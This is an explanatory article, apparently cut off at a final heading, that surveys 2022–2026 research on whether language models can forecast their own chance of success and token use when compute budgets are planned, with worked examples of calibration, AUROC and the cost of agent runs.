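# Can language models estimate task difficulty and token needs when planning a compute budget?

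## What a model must predict to plan a compute budget

A compute budget limits how much computation a language model may use on a piece of work. Developers usually set it in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, or in the money those tokens cost. Planning a budget means dividing it among several tasks, or among the steps of one long task, before the work begins. Whoever plans the budget has to forecast which tasks the model can solve and how many tokens each will take. Researchers now test whether the model can make those forecasts about itself.

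The question matters most for agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own, calling tools such as a search engine or a code runner and reading the results. A coding agent might have thirty open bug reports and enough tokens for about half of them. Before seeing any results, it must decide which to take on, in what order, and how many tokens to give each. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) builds a test around this situation, which it compares to a student taking a timed exam. Working systems already make such commitments. The paper's examples are research agents that send out a batch of sub-agents and wait for the batch to finish, and coding agents whose operators set a cost cap for each issue in advance.

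### Tokens, effort and money

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Input tokens are what a model receives, such as instructions, documents and tool results, and output tokens are what it writes. Reasoning models also write out long reasoning that the user never sees, and providers bill these hidden tokens as output. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* puts their number at a few hundred to tens of thousands. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning.

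The lengths of the question and the visible answer are poor guides to how many tokens a model uses. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the same competition problem about a lottery. Both answered correctly and at similar length, but GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600 hidden tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000.

The bill is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list had GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for cached input, which is text that its servers have already processed and can reuse. One output token of GPT-6.2 Astra therefore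 costs as much as five fresh input tokens or a hundred cached ones.

Generating text takes time, computing power and money roughly in proportion to its length, so Al Nazi and Roy Dipta use output tokens as the measure of a model's effort, much as psychologists use study time for students. This works well enough when a model answers a single question, but badly for agents, because an agent rereads its whole conversation at every step. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for this effect: if a stretch of work adds *g* tokens to the conversation and *n* more calls to the model follow, those calls process *n* × *g* extra input tokens in total.

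The total number of tokens read grows faster than the number of calls, because each call rereads the conversation so far. Suppose the first call reads 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000 to the conversation. Ten calls then read 190,000 tokens and twenty read 580,000, so doubling the calls roughly triples the tokens read. A small error in forecasting the number of calls therefore becomes a larger error in tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that input dominated the cost of coding agents even after the discount for cached text.

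It can also be unclear which tokens a budget counts. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the documentation for a feature that shows the model a token countdown, gives the example of a three-turn security audit. The model writes 15,000 tokens and its tools return another 4,000, so the countdown falls by 19,000. But the developer's program resends the conversation on every turn, which adds up to about 20,800 input tokens and brings the total for input and output to nearly 36,000. A forecast of 15,000 tokens would match the output exactly but would be less than half of that total.

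### Forecasts and the decision built on them

A planner needs to know whether the model can solve a task, how much compute an attempt will use, and how much extra compute would help. All three depend on the model as well as the task. Difficulty here means how likely this particular model is to fail, which is different from a human expert's rating of the task. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *CODA*, a method for training models to match effort to difficulty, that the same question becomes easier as a model improves.

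What more spending would buy is the least familiar of these forecasts. It takes the form of a quality curve, the expected quality of the result as a function of the tokens spent. Wu and colleagues use the chance of a correct answer as the measure of quality and define the net value of spending *n* tokens on a question *q* as

U(n) = P(correct | q, n) − λ · C(n)

where C(n) is the cost of the tokens and λ sets how much correctness a unit of cost must earn. Spending should continue as long as a few more tokens raise the chance of success by more than their price, and stop when they no longer do.

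Easy tasks reach that point early. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small model. On elementary word problems, a version that averaged 104 tokens per answer scored 92.8% and one that averaged 803 scored 92.5%. On a 2024 mathematics competition, a version that used about 6,700 tokens scored 22.1% and one that used about 9,600 scored 25.8%. The versions also differ in training, so these results are only a rough guide to the shape of the curves.

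When tasks share a token budget, the next tokens should go to the task whose chance of success they would raise most. If another 1,000 tokens would raise one task's chance from 85% to 88% and a harder task's from 30% to 50%, they should go to the harder task, even though the easier one is still more likely to succeed. Allocating tokens by chance of success alone would favor the easier task.

Planning a compute budget means deciding which tasks to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens. Order matters because the budget may run out before every task has been attempted. TRIAGE names four judgments: feasibility and cost (in tokens), which are forecasts, and selection and sequencing, which are decisions. Separating forecasts from decisions is useful because a model can forecast well and then divide the budget badly, and a poor plan does not reveal which of the two went wrong. Different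 systems can also handle the two parts. Given each task's value and token requirement, an ordinary algorithm can choose the best set that fits the budget, a textbook exercise called the knapsack problem.

### A forecast about a random process

A language model usually draws each token at random from the likely continuations. An early draw can lead to a short solution or a long dead end, and in an agent a different first step also brings back different results from the tools. So the same model uses different amounts of compute on the same task, by a factor of almost ten in the most extreme case that Chen and colleagues measured. The planner also can't inspect the computation it is forecasting, because it hasn't happened yet. In Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's set-up, the planner predicts what a separate run of the same model would do.

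A model must therefore forecast a spread of outcomes, which a single number can summarize in several ways. Suppose five runs of one task use 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 4,000 and 13,500 tokens. The median, 3,000, is a good guess for a typical run, while the mean, 5,000, is the right figure for estimating total token use over many such tasks. As a hard limit, 3,000 would cut off two of the five runs and 5,000 would cut off one. A prompt that asks for "an estimate" doesn't specify which kind of number the model should give.

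Random variation in compute use matters less when a budget covers many tasks. If 25 similar tasks each vary independently by 30% around their expected compute use, their total varies by only 6%. Consistent forecasting errors do not shrink this way, so a model that underestimates the compute for every task by half will also underestimate the total by half.

Success is also random. If a model gives itself a 70% chance of completing a task and then fails, that one failure doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Only results from many tasks can show that.

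### How to measure a forecast

Studies of token forecasts often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together. The usual kind, Pearson's, reaches 1 when forecasts plotted against actual token counts lie on a rising straight line. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, depend only on the order of the values. None of them measures whether the forecasts are close to the actual counts, as this example of three tasks and two forecasters shows.

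| | Actual tokens | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Task 2 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Task 3 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 28,000 | 7,000 | 28,000 |

Forecaster A puts the tasks in the right order, with a correlation of 1, but every task would stop a quarter of the way through if A's predictions were used as limits. Forecaster B gets the order wrong, with a correlation of about −0.76, yet two of the three tasks would finish within B's limits. Medical researchers had the same problem when they compared measuring instruments, and *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986) concluded that using correlation for this purpose is misleading.

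A's forecasts are biased, meaning they have a consistent error in one direction. Bias in token forecasts is most naturally stated as a ratio, and here actual use is four times the forecast. Anyone with records of past runs could correct A's forecasts perfectly by multiplying them by four. This correction works only if the ratio is the same for small and large tasks, which a high correlation does not guarantee. In an example from *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, two raters' scores correlate at 0.94 although they differ in one direction at the low end of the scale and in the opposite direction at the high end.

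Another common measure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the error whether the prediction is too high or too low. It is meaningful only relative to average token use. In tests of the predictor that Ouyang and colleagues trained, the mean absolute error on long-document tasks was 32,200 tokens, only 4.2% of average use, while on exam-style questions it was 8,000 tokens, or 15.8%.

The two main properties of success forecasts are calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if the stated chances match the results, so that a model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gave an 80% chance. Discrimination is the model's ability to tell the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), which studies the confidence that models state after answering, shows how much the two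 can differ. A model that reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. Conversely, a model that solves 70% of its tasks and gives each of them a 70% chance is well calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for choosing among them.

The usual score for discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Servajean and Servajean caution against overinterpreting differences in AUROC between models, because it also depends on how well each model does the underlying task.

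Finally, a forecast can be a range, such as one meant to contain the actual token count 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of ranges that do contain it. Ouyang and colleagues found that coverage for these 90% ranges was 52.7% when the model made its own forecast before starting and 82.0% when the trained predictor made the forecast. The width of the range also matters, because a range from zero to a billion tokens always contains the actual count.

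### Ranking tasks and setting limits

Whether a model's self-estimates are reliable enough depends on their use. Ranking tasks by difficulty or compute use requires only discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks are harder or need more compute, so a constant bias does no harm. Bai and colleagues suggest that such coarse forecasts could be used to warn users, or ask for their approval, before an expensive run. Working out how many of the ranked tasks a budget will cover also requires accurate estimates of how much compute they will use.

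Forecasts that set limits have to meet a higher standard, because they must predict the actual number of tokens and allow for runs that use unusually many. The effect of an error depends on whether the limit is advisory or enforced. The countdown in Anthropic's feature is advisory, and the model may overrun it, but a figure that is clearly too small can lead the model to decline the task, shrink it or stop early. A separate setting caps the output of each request. OpenAI warns that under an enforced limit like this, a reasoning model can use up its allowance before it writes any visible answer, and the customer still pays for the hidden tokens. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Anthropic recommends running a representative sample of tasks without a budget, recording how many tokens they use, and starting with a budget at the 99th percentile.

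Such generous margins are harder to fit when tasks share one budget. Suppose ten tasks behave like the one above, whose five runs used between 2,000 and 13,500 tokens. The budget is 30,000 tokens, and unused tokens reserved for one task cannot go to another. A limit of 13,500 tokens per task would let every run finish, but the budget would cover only two tasks. Lowering the limit to 3,000 would cover all ten, of which about six would finish. To find the better limit, the planner needs the distribution of a task's likely token use, which a single estimate does not provide.

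## Predicting whether a task can be solved

The planner first needs to predict whether the model can solve the task, because any tokens used on a task it cannot solve are wasted, whatever the limit. The usual method is to show the model the task, tell it not to start work, and ask for its chance of success as a percentage.

Researchers can also let the model choose between attempting a task and declining it. In one game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model could pass on a quiz question or answer it, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Researchers can ask the model for a rating instead, such as how much effort a task needs on a scale from 1 to 10. If they can see the model's next-token probabilities, they can pose a question with two lettered options and read the probability of each letter. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses this method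 to ask a model whether it knows an answer before it gives one. The paper treats the resulting probability as a chance of success only after correcting it against questions with known results.

A percentage chance of success can be used directly in a budget calculation. A decision to attempt a task also depends on how much risk the model accepts. A rating of 7 is of little use until past results show how often tasks with that rating are solved.

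To score the forecasts, researchers have the same model attempt the tasks separately. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. Errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, so many studies also report the expected calibration error. This groups similar forecasts and averages the size of the gap between forecast and success rate across the groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. AUROC measures only how well the forecasts rank solved tasks above failed ones.

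### Early results on short questions

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study that tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, short coding problems and similar questions. In one test, the model wrote an answer and then gave the probability that it was correct. In the other, before writing anything, it gave the probability that it knew the answer. A planner needs the second forecast, and the models needed extra training to make it. The researchers sampled answers to each question, checked them, and trained an additional output on the model to predict whether they were correct.

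The largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well on multiple-choice questions. A predictor trained only on trivia also helped identify which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions the model would get right, but its probabilities on these new question types were poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that the predictor might have learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones this particular model can answer, a doubt that still applies to this kind of work. When they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, the models were somewhat better at predicting their own results than each other's.

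Later studies often skip the extra training and have the model state its estimate in text, which also works for commercial models whose internals are not accessible. The research has moved from single questions to tasks carried out by agents.

### Coding tasks and contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem, warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", and asked only for its chance of success as a percentage. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast.

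Every model's average forecast was higher than its success rate, but most models ranked the tasks better than chance. Among the Llama and GPT models, overconfidence and ranking showed no trend with general capability. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better than the less capable ones, although most Claude models ranked tasks less well than several of the other models.

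In the second experiment, models received a series of nine contracts, each for one BigCodeBench task. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code passed its tests and cost $1 if it failed. The model could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting everything and declining everything both had an expected profit of zero, while a model with perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents per contract. The model could see the record of earlier contracts and was told that past failures on accepted contracts were a sign of overconfidence. Each model went through 512 series.

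Experience reduced overconfidence in some models but did not eliminate it in any. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, and its profit rose even though it got no better at ranking the tasks.

Profit can rise this way because an overconfident model can rank tasks usefully but still accept too many of them. When half the tasks are solvable, the expected profit per contract, in dollars, is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks the model accepts and the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts. A model that accepts 98% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones earns 4 cents per contract. With much the same ranking but a stricter cutoff, it might accept 65% and 35%, and earn 15 cents.

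Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions followed from their forecasts. They did, quite consistently: at a given level of profit, each model tended to accept contracts above some stated chance of success and decline those below it. At this cutoff *p*, accepting and declining are equally attractive. If u(w) is the value to the model of having earned *w* dollars, then

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

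All the models had cutoffs above 50%, which means they were risk-averse, valuing each further dollar less than the one before. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that inflated forecasts explain the poor results. The consistent cutoffs support this conclusion, but the rise in u(w) with wealth does not, because the equation gives that result for any cutoff between 0 and 100%. A model that discounted its own inflated forecasts would make the same choices as a risk-averse one.

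The choice of tasks also limits the experiment. For most models, the contracts came from 271 tasks that all of them had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, leaving out the 676 on which they differed. A general sense of which tasks are hard would therefore have been enough to do well, without knowing the model's particular strengths.

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in existing software. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic had up to 70 tool calls per task and gave a new estimate after each call. Four of the models used hidden reasoning this time, since no model could finish such a task before giving its first estimate. Those four did no better than the rest on overconfidence or ranking, and sometimes did worse. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they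 worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less so.

### Newer models

The gap between predicted and actual success was larger on harder coding tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. Before each attempt, a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not change or run it. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, but its success rate was 22%. AUROC was 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini. These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.75.

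Asking several models would not have helped much. All three made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Showing the agent the finished code did not help either. AUROCs were slightly lower for all three models, though the differences were within the margin of error. In one case, a change to a web browser's dark mode, the predicted chance of success rose from 45% before the attempt to 82% after the agent read a solution that looked plausible but failed.

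*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested models on nine sets of short factual, logical and mathematical questions and found that their estimates were generally better after answering than before, especially in mathematics. Before answering, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average AUROC of 0.61 on both factual and mathematical questions and 0.73 on logical ones, while five open models averaged between 0.56 and 0.61.

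*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two small models on tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. Each model made its forecast from the task description alone. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Model | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
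|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

Adding the two TBLite columns gives average forecasts of roughly 86%, 77% and 80%. These are much closer together than the success rates, so GLM-5.2 may be better calibrated largely because it solves more of the tasks. Its Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But forecasting its average success rate of 73% for every task would have done better, scoring 0.20 or lower, so by this measure the model's forecasts for individual tasks were no more useful than that average.

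### Hard for people, hard for the model

Difficulty ratings may be a poor substitute for a model's self-estimates, because a task that is hard for people may be easy for a model. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 models to rate exam questions in medicine, English and mathematics, and compared the ratings with real students' results. The average rank correlation was only 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The students' results would not have shown where the models fail either, because at least 90% of the models could solve 70% of the medical exam questions in the hardest third for students.

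Li and colleagues then used the models' difficulty ratings to predict the models' own mistakes. The average AUROC was 0.56, with GPT-5 highest at 0.67. They conclude that models lack insight into their limits, but the test doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The models rated the questions as an examiner would, with the correct answers provided, and were not asked whether they could solve the questions themselves. The result shows that a model's difficulty ratings are poor predictors of its own success.

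A model's ratings of its own work are more useful. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Effort and ability generally predicted failure as well as confidence did, or better. Using the best rating for each model raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average, but this overstates the gain a planner could expect, because the best rating was picked after seeing the results. Effort was most informative for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked better for recalling facts. Forecasts were also more reliable when models considered these qualities before starting a task.

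However, the model needs to see the individual task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to rate their skill from a general description of a prediction task and found the ratings comparatively unreliable.

### Difficulty information inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can contain information that its stated forecast leaves out. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, usually a weighted sum of the activations, on tasks with known results. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) trained probes on 60 models. For competition mathematics, the best probe had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty measured from people's results. For elementary word problems, with difficulty measured from language models' results, the best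 probe reached 0.58. The two sets contain different problems, which could account for part of the gap.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed that problem by predicting both difficulty for students and the model's own success rate on the same competition questions. Their probes, which used activations from before the model wrote anything, reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with student difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. A predictor that used only the words in the question reached 0.72 to 0.74 for student difficulty, so much of that information was already in the wording. The same method reached only 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate, so the activations added information about the model itself.

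Extra reasoning made success harder to predict. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, the correlation between a simple probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. On separate mathematics tests, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe recovered most of the lost AUROC but predicted success rates even less well than the simple one. Even at high effort, the simple probe predicted the model's failures better than difficulty for humans did.

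Kale compared probes with the forecasts that five open models stated before answering. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.11 on facts, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. Their calibration error was lower by 0.18 on facts and 0.20 on logic, but by only 0.01 on mathematics. The probes had an advantage because they had learned from past results, while the stated forecasts had not been corrected using such results. Correcting the overall level of the stated forecasts would probably have closed some of the calibration gap, but it would not have improved their ranking.

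Other studies also find that a model's stated confidence omits information that probes can recover from its internals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, and that these reports barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Probes reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe on a reasoning model was well calibrated, while the model's stated confidence was too high. The probe mainly detected which questions the model could answer, so it was poor at choosing among several answers to one question but is useful for choosing among tasks. Probes require access to a model's internals, so customers of closed models cannot use them. A later section covers predictors trained to allocate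 tokens.

### How overconfidence affects a budget

If a model is equally overconfident on every task, its estimates still rank the tasks in the same order, and past results can be used to correct how high the estimates are. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a standard correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished code, which reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a correction can't improve the ranking. Gemini's estimates were nearly all around 99%, and correcting them would only lower them to around 22%.

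Even uniform overconfidence, if uncorrected, can lead a planner that weighs the chance of success against cost to fund attempts that lose money on average. Suppose success is worth $1 and an attempt costs 40 cents. At a stated chance of 70%, the attempt appears to gain 30 cents on average, but if the true chance is 30%, it loses 10 cents on average.

The larger problem is that the forecasts rank tasks poorly. For example, a model might be able to solve 35 of 100 tasks, with a budget for 50 attempts that use equal compute. It would solve 17 or 18 tasks if they were chosen at random, and all 35 if they were ranked perfectly. With an AUROC of 0.62, like that of GPT-5.2-Codex, it would solve about 21, assuming that the scores of solvable and unsolvable tasks follow bell curves of equal width. The forecasts would therefore deliver only about a fifth of the possible gain over random choice.

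The errors are also more likely to cause wasted attempts than missed opportunities. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates of the chance of success made before, during and after the work. They found that 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

In an example from Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of solving one task at 88%, then failed all 32 attempts. It estimated 18% for another task, which it solved once. A planner following these forecasts would put its tokens into the first task. If the 88% were correct, three failures in a row would happen less than once in 500 times. A planner that watched the results could therefore give up early, but one that had committed the tokens in advance could not. GLM-5.2 also estimated its chance of solving the first task at 88%, and it succeeded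 in 26 of 32 attempts.

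## Predicting token use before the work starts

After deciding that a task is worth attempting, a planner must estimate how many tokens the attempt will use. This should be easiest when the model reads a question once and writes a single reply. Token use is harder to forecast for agents, which call the model many times.

### The length of a single answer

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, asked seven models to predict how many words they would write in reply to each of 175 instructions. The researchers wanted to use the predictions for scheduling. A server that answers questions in batches has to wait for the longest reply in each batch, so grouping questions whose replies will be similar in length saves computing time.

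In the first of two tests, the model wrote its prediction and then its reply, with the prediction still in view. In the second, its prediction was compared with a reply it wrote to the original instruction, which didn't mention length. GPT-4's predictions were off by an average of 22 words in the first test and 100 in the second. Claude's were off by 37 and 63. Vicuna, a small open model, did about equally badly in both tests because its prediction had little effect on the length of the reply it then wrote.

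GPT-4's error of 22 words mostly reflects its ability to write to a given length, so the error of 100 words is the better measure of its forecasting. All of its predictions came within 100 words of the actual length in the first test, but only 55% did in the second. A planner could make the estimate more accurate by showing it to the model before the model writes. But the model may then shorten or pad its reply to fit, and the estimate would no longer show how much writing the task needs.

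Zheng and colleagues found that models had a better grasp of words than of tokens as a unit of length. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports the same for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and that three small models misjudged the length of generated text by more as the text got longer. A planner could ask for a forecast in words and convert it to tokens, but the usual rate of about four tokens to three words applies to ordinary English, not code.

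### Turning an estimate into a budget

*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called TALE. The model first reads the question and estimates the minimum number of tokens it needs for a complete and accurate response. It then gets the question again, with an instruction to think step by step and use fewer tokens than it estimated, but this limit is not enforced.

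Han and colleagues used a form of binary search to find a good token budget. They started with the length of the model's unrestricted answer, halved it, and put the result in the prompt as a limit. They kept halving the limit until the answer was wrong. This assumes that a model that fails with one budget will also fail with every smaller one, which held for 91% of a sample of elementary word problems. The method finds the smallest workable budget only to within a factor of two. It also requires knowing the correct answer, so a planner can't use it on a new task.

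The search showed that a very small budget can produce a longer answer than a moderate one. On one word problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote 258 tokens with no limit, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. Han and colleagues call this effect token elasticity, and suggest that a model goes back to reasoning at length when it cannot meet a tight limit. They therefore added a second condition to the search, requiring each smaller budget to also reduce the number of tokens the model uses.

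The estimated budgets saved many tokens. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on three of the six question sets, with the average for all six:

| Questions | Tokens, no budget | Tokens, estimated budget | Accuracy, no budget | Accuracy, estimated budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems that already contain the answer | 253 | 23 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Elementary word problems | 318 | 77 | 81.4% | 84.5% |
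| College mathematics | 676 | 260 | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| Average of six sets | 461 | 149 | 83.8% | 81.0% |

On the college questions, accuracy fell by eight points with the token saving, so the estimated budget was probably too small for some of them. The reasoning model o3-mini lost less than one point on the same questions while using 42% fewer tokens.

These savings show that prompting for brevity works, but they are weak evidence that the model can forecast its token use. A fixed limit for every question might have saved as much, and the main comparisons were with unrestricted reasoning and with answering directly. The table does hint at some forecasting ability. Without budgets, the college questions used 2.7 times as many tokens as the problems that contain their own answers, and with estimated budgets they used more than 11 times as many. The model may have given the trivial questions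 much smaller budgets, but a uniform request for brevity could also have widened the gap, because the model can leave more out of its answers to trivial questions.

Han and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini's estimates were generally close to the budgets that their search found. This is better evidence, but the search finds a good number to put in a prompt, not the number of tokens the model will use. For the word problem above, 50 was a good number for the prompt, but the model wrote 86 tokens, so a planner that reserved 50 would have been well short.

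*How Much is Left?* (2026) found that the internal activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also carry information about the length of their answers. A later section covers both predictors based on activations and models trained to state a budget.

### Variation between identical runs

Random variation limits how accurate any forecast can be. Chen and colleagues measured this variation for three reasoning models on 60 competition mathematics problems. After an initial run of each problem, they sent the identical prompt to each model five more times on different days. For each model and problem, they calculated how much the number of hidden reasoning tokens varied around its average across the six runs.

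The standard deviation of token use, a measure of typical spread, averaged 38% of the mean for GPT-5 Mini, 24% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the longest of the six runs used 2.6 times as many tokens as the shortest. The paper highlights a ratio of 9.7, which comes from one problem with GPT-5 Mini. The highest ratio was 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Chen and colleagues give the average spread as 29% and conclude that even a perfect predictor would be off by at least that much on average. This is a little too pessimistic, because if the runs follow a bell curve, the average error of the best possible forecast is about 80% of the standard deviation, or 23% here. The figures for the three models also average 25%, not 29%. For Gemini 3 Flash alone, the minimum error would be about 10%. These limits apply to one attempt at one question, not to the total for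 many.

Most of the difficulty lies in predicting the average itself. Chen and colleagues took about 12,000 questions from nine sets, fitted three simple predictors of a question's cost to 80% of them, and tested the predictors on the rest. Always guessing a model's average cost gave an average error of 3.98 cents per question. Accounting for question length reduced this only to 3.94 cents, while averaging the costs of the five most similar past questions reduced it to 3.06 cents.

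That third method accounted for 54% of the variation in cost for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without extended reasoning, but 10% for GPT-5.2 and less than 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results show that a reasoning model's cost can depend very little on anything visible in the question. They don't measure self-estimates, because the models didn't forecast their own use in this test.

Listed prices alone are not enough to forecast cost. Chen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs on each of the nine sets, and in 22% of the comparisons the model with the lower listed price cost more in total, in the worst case 28 times as much. When they left out the cost of hidden tokens, the average number of these reversals fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per set. A planner that switches models therefore needs a new token forecast as well as the new price.

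### Forecasts by coding agents

Bai and colleagues tested whether coding agents can forecast their own token use, using eight models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B. Each model attempted each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified four times, working through OpenHands, a program that lets a model edit files and run code. An average attempt used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code.

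To get the forecasts, the researchers asked the same agents to estimate how many tokens a repair would take instead of making it. The agents could search the code, read files and run existing tests. They returned separate totals for input and output tokens, with a breakdown by stage, such as initial reading, debugging and verification. The prompt included a human-written example in which an agent inspects some code and forecasts 1,250,000 input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Each model made three forecasts for every task.

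The forecasts correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in actual use. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the other models. Output was easier to predict than input for every model except Kimi K2, which had the best correlation for input, at 0.38.

All eight models usually underestimated both input and output tokens, and the gap was larger for input. Input forecasts stayed within a fairly narrow range even for tasks that used millions of tokens. Bai and colleagues show this in plots of forecasts against actual counts but don't state an average shortfall for each model.

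The example in the prompt might have caused the underestimates by giving the models a number to copy, so the researchers tested this by removing it. Most models then failed to follow the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still produced forecasts, but their underestimates got worse, and their correlations with actual use fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had therefore been helping, perhaps by showing roughly how large the totals can be, so the figure of 0.39 partly reflects information that a person supplied.

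Random variation between runs is too small to explain such weak correlations. The longest of a model's four runs on a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, although the ratio reached 30 in the most extreme case. With four runs, a ratio of two implies a standard deviation of roughly a third of the mean. Bai and colleagues average their token counts over the four runs, which halves this to about a sixth. Token use varies much more between tasks, with a gap of about 7 million tokens between the highest and lowest. A good forecaster could have predicted much of that difference.

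Agents spend some of their tokens on detours that are hard to predict. In the runs of a task that used more tokens, agents more often reopened and re-edited files. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then leveled off.

Bai and colleagues compared the 230 tasks that all eight models solved with the 100 that all eight failed. The models generally used more tokens on the failed tasks, by less than 500,000 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but by about 2 million for Kimi K2. The overconfidence described in the previous section could lead models to underestimate token use, because a model that overestimates its chance of success may predict the tokens needed for a successful run. Bai and colleagues did not test this connection.

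### A test on newer models

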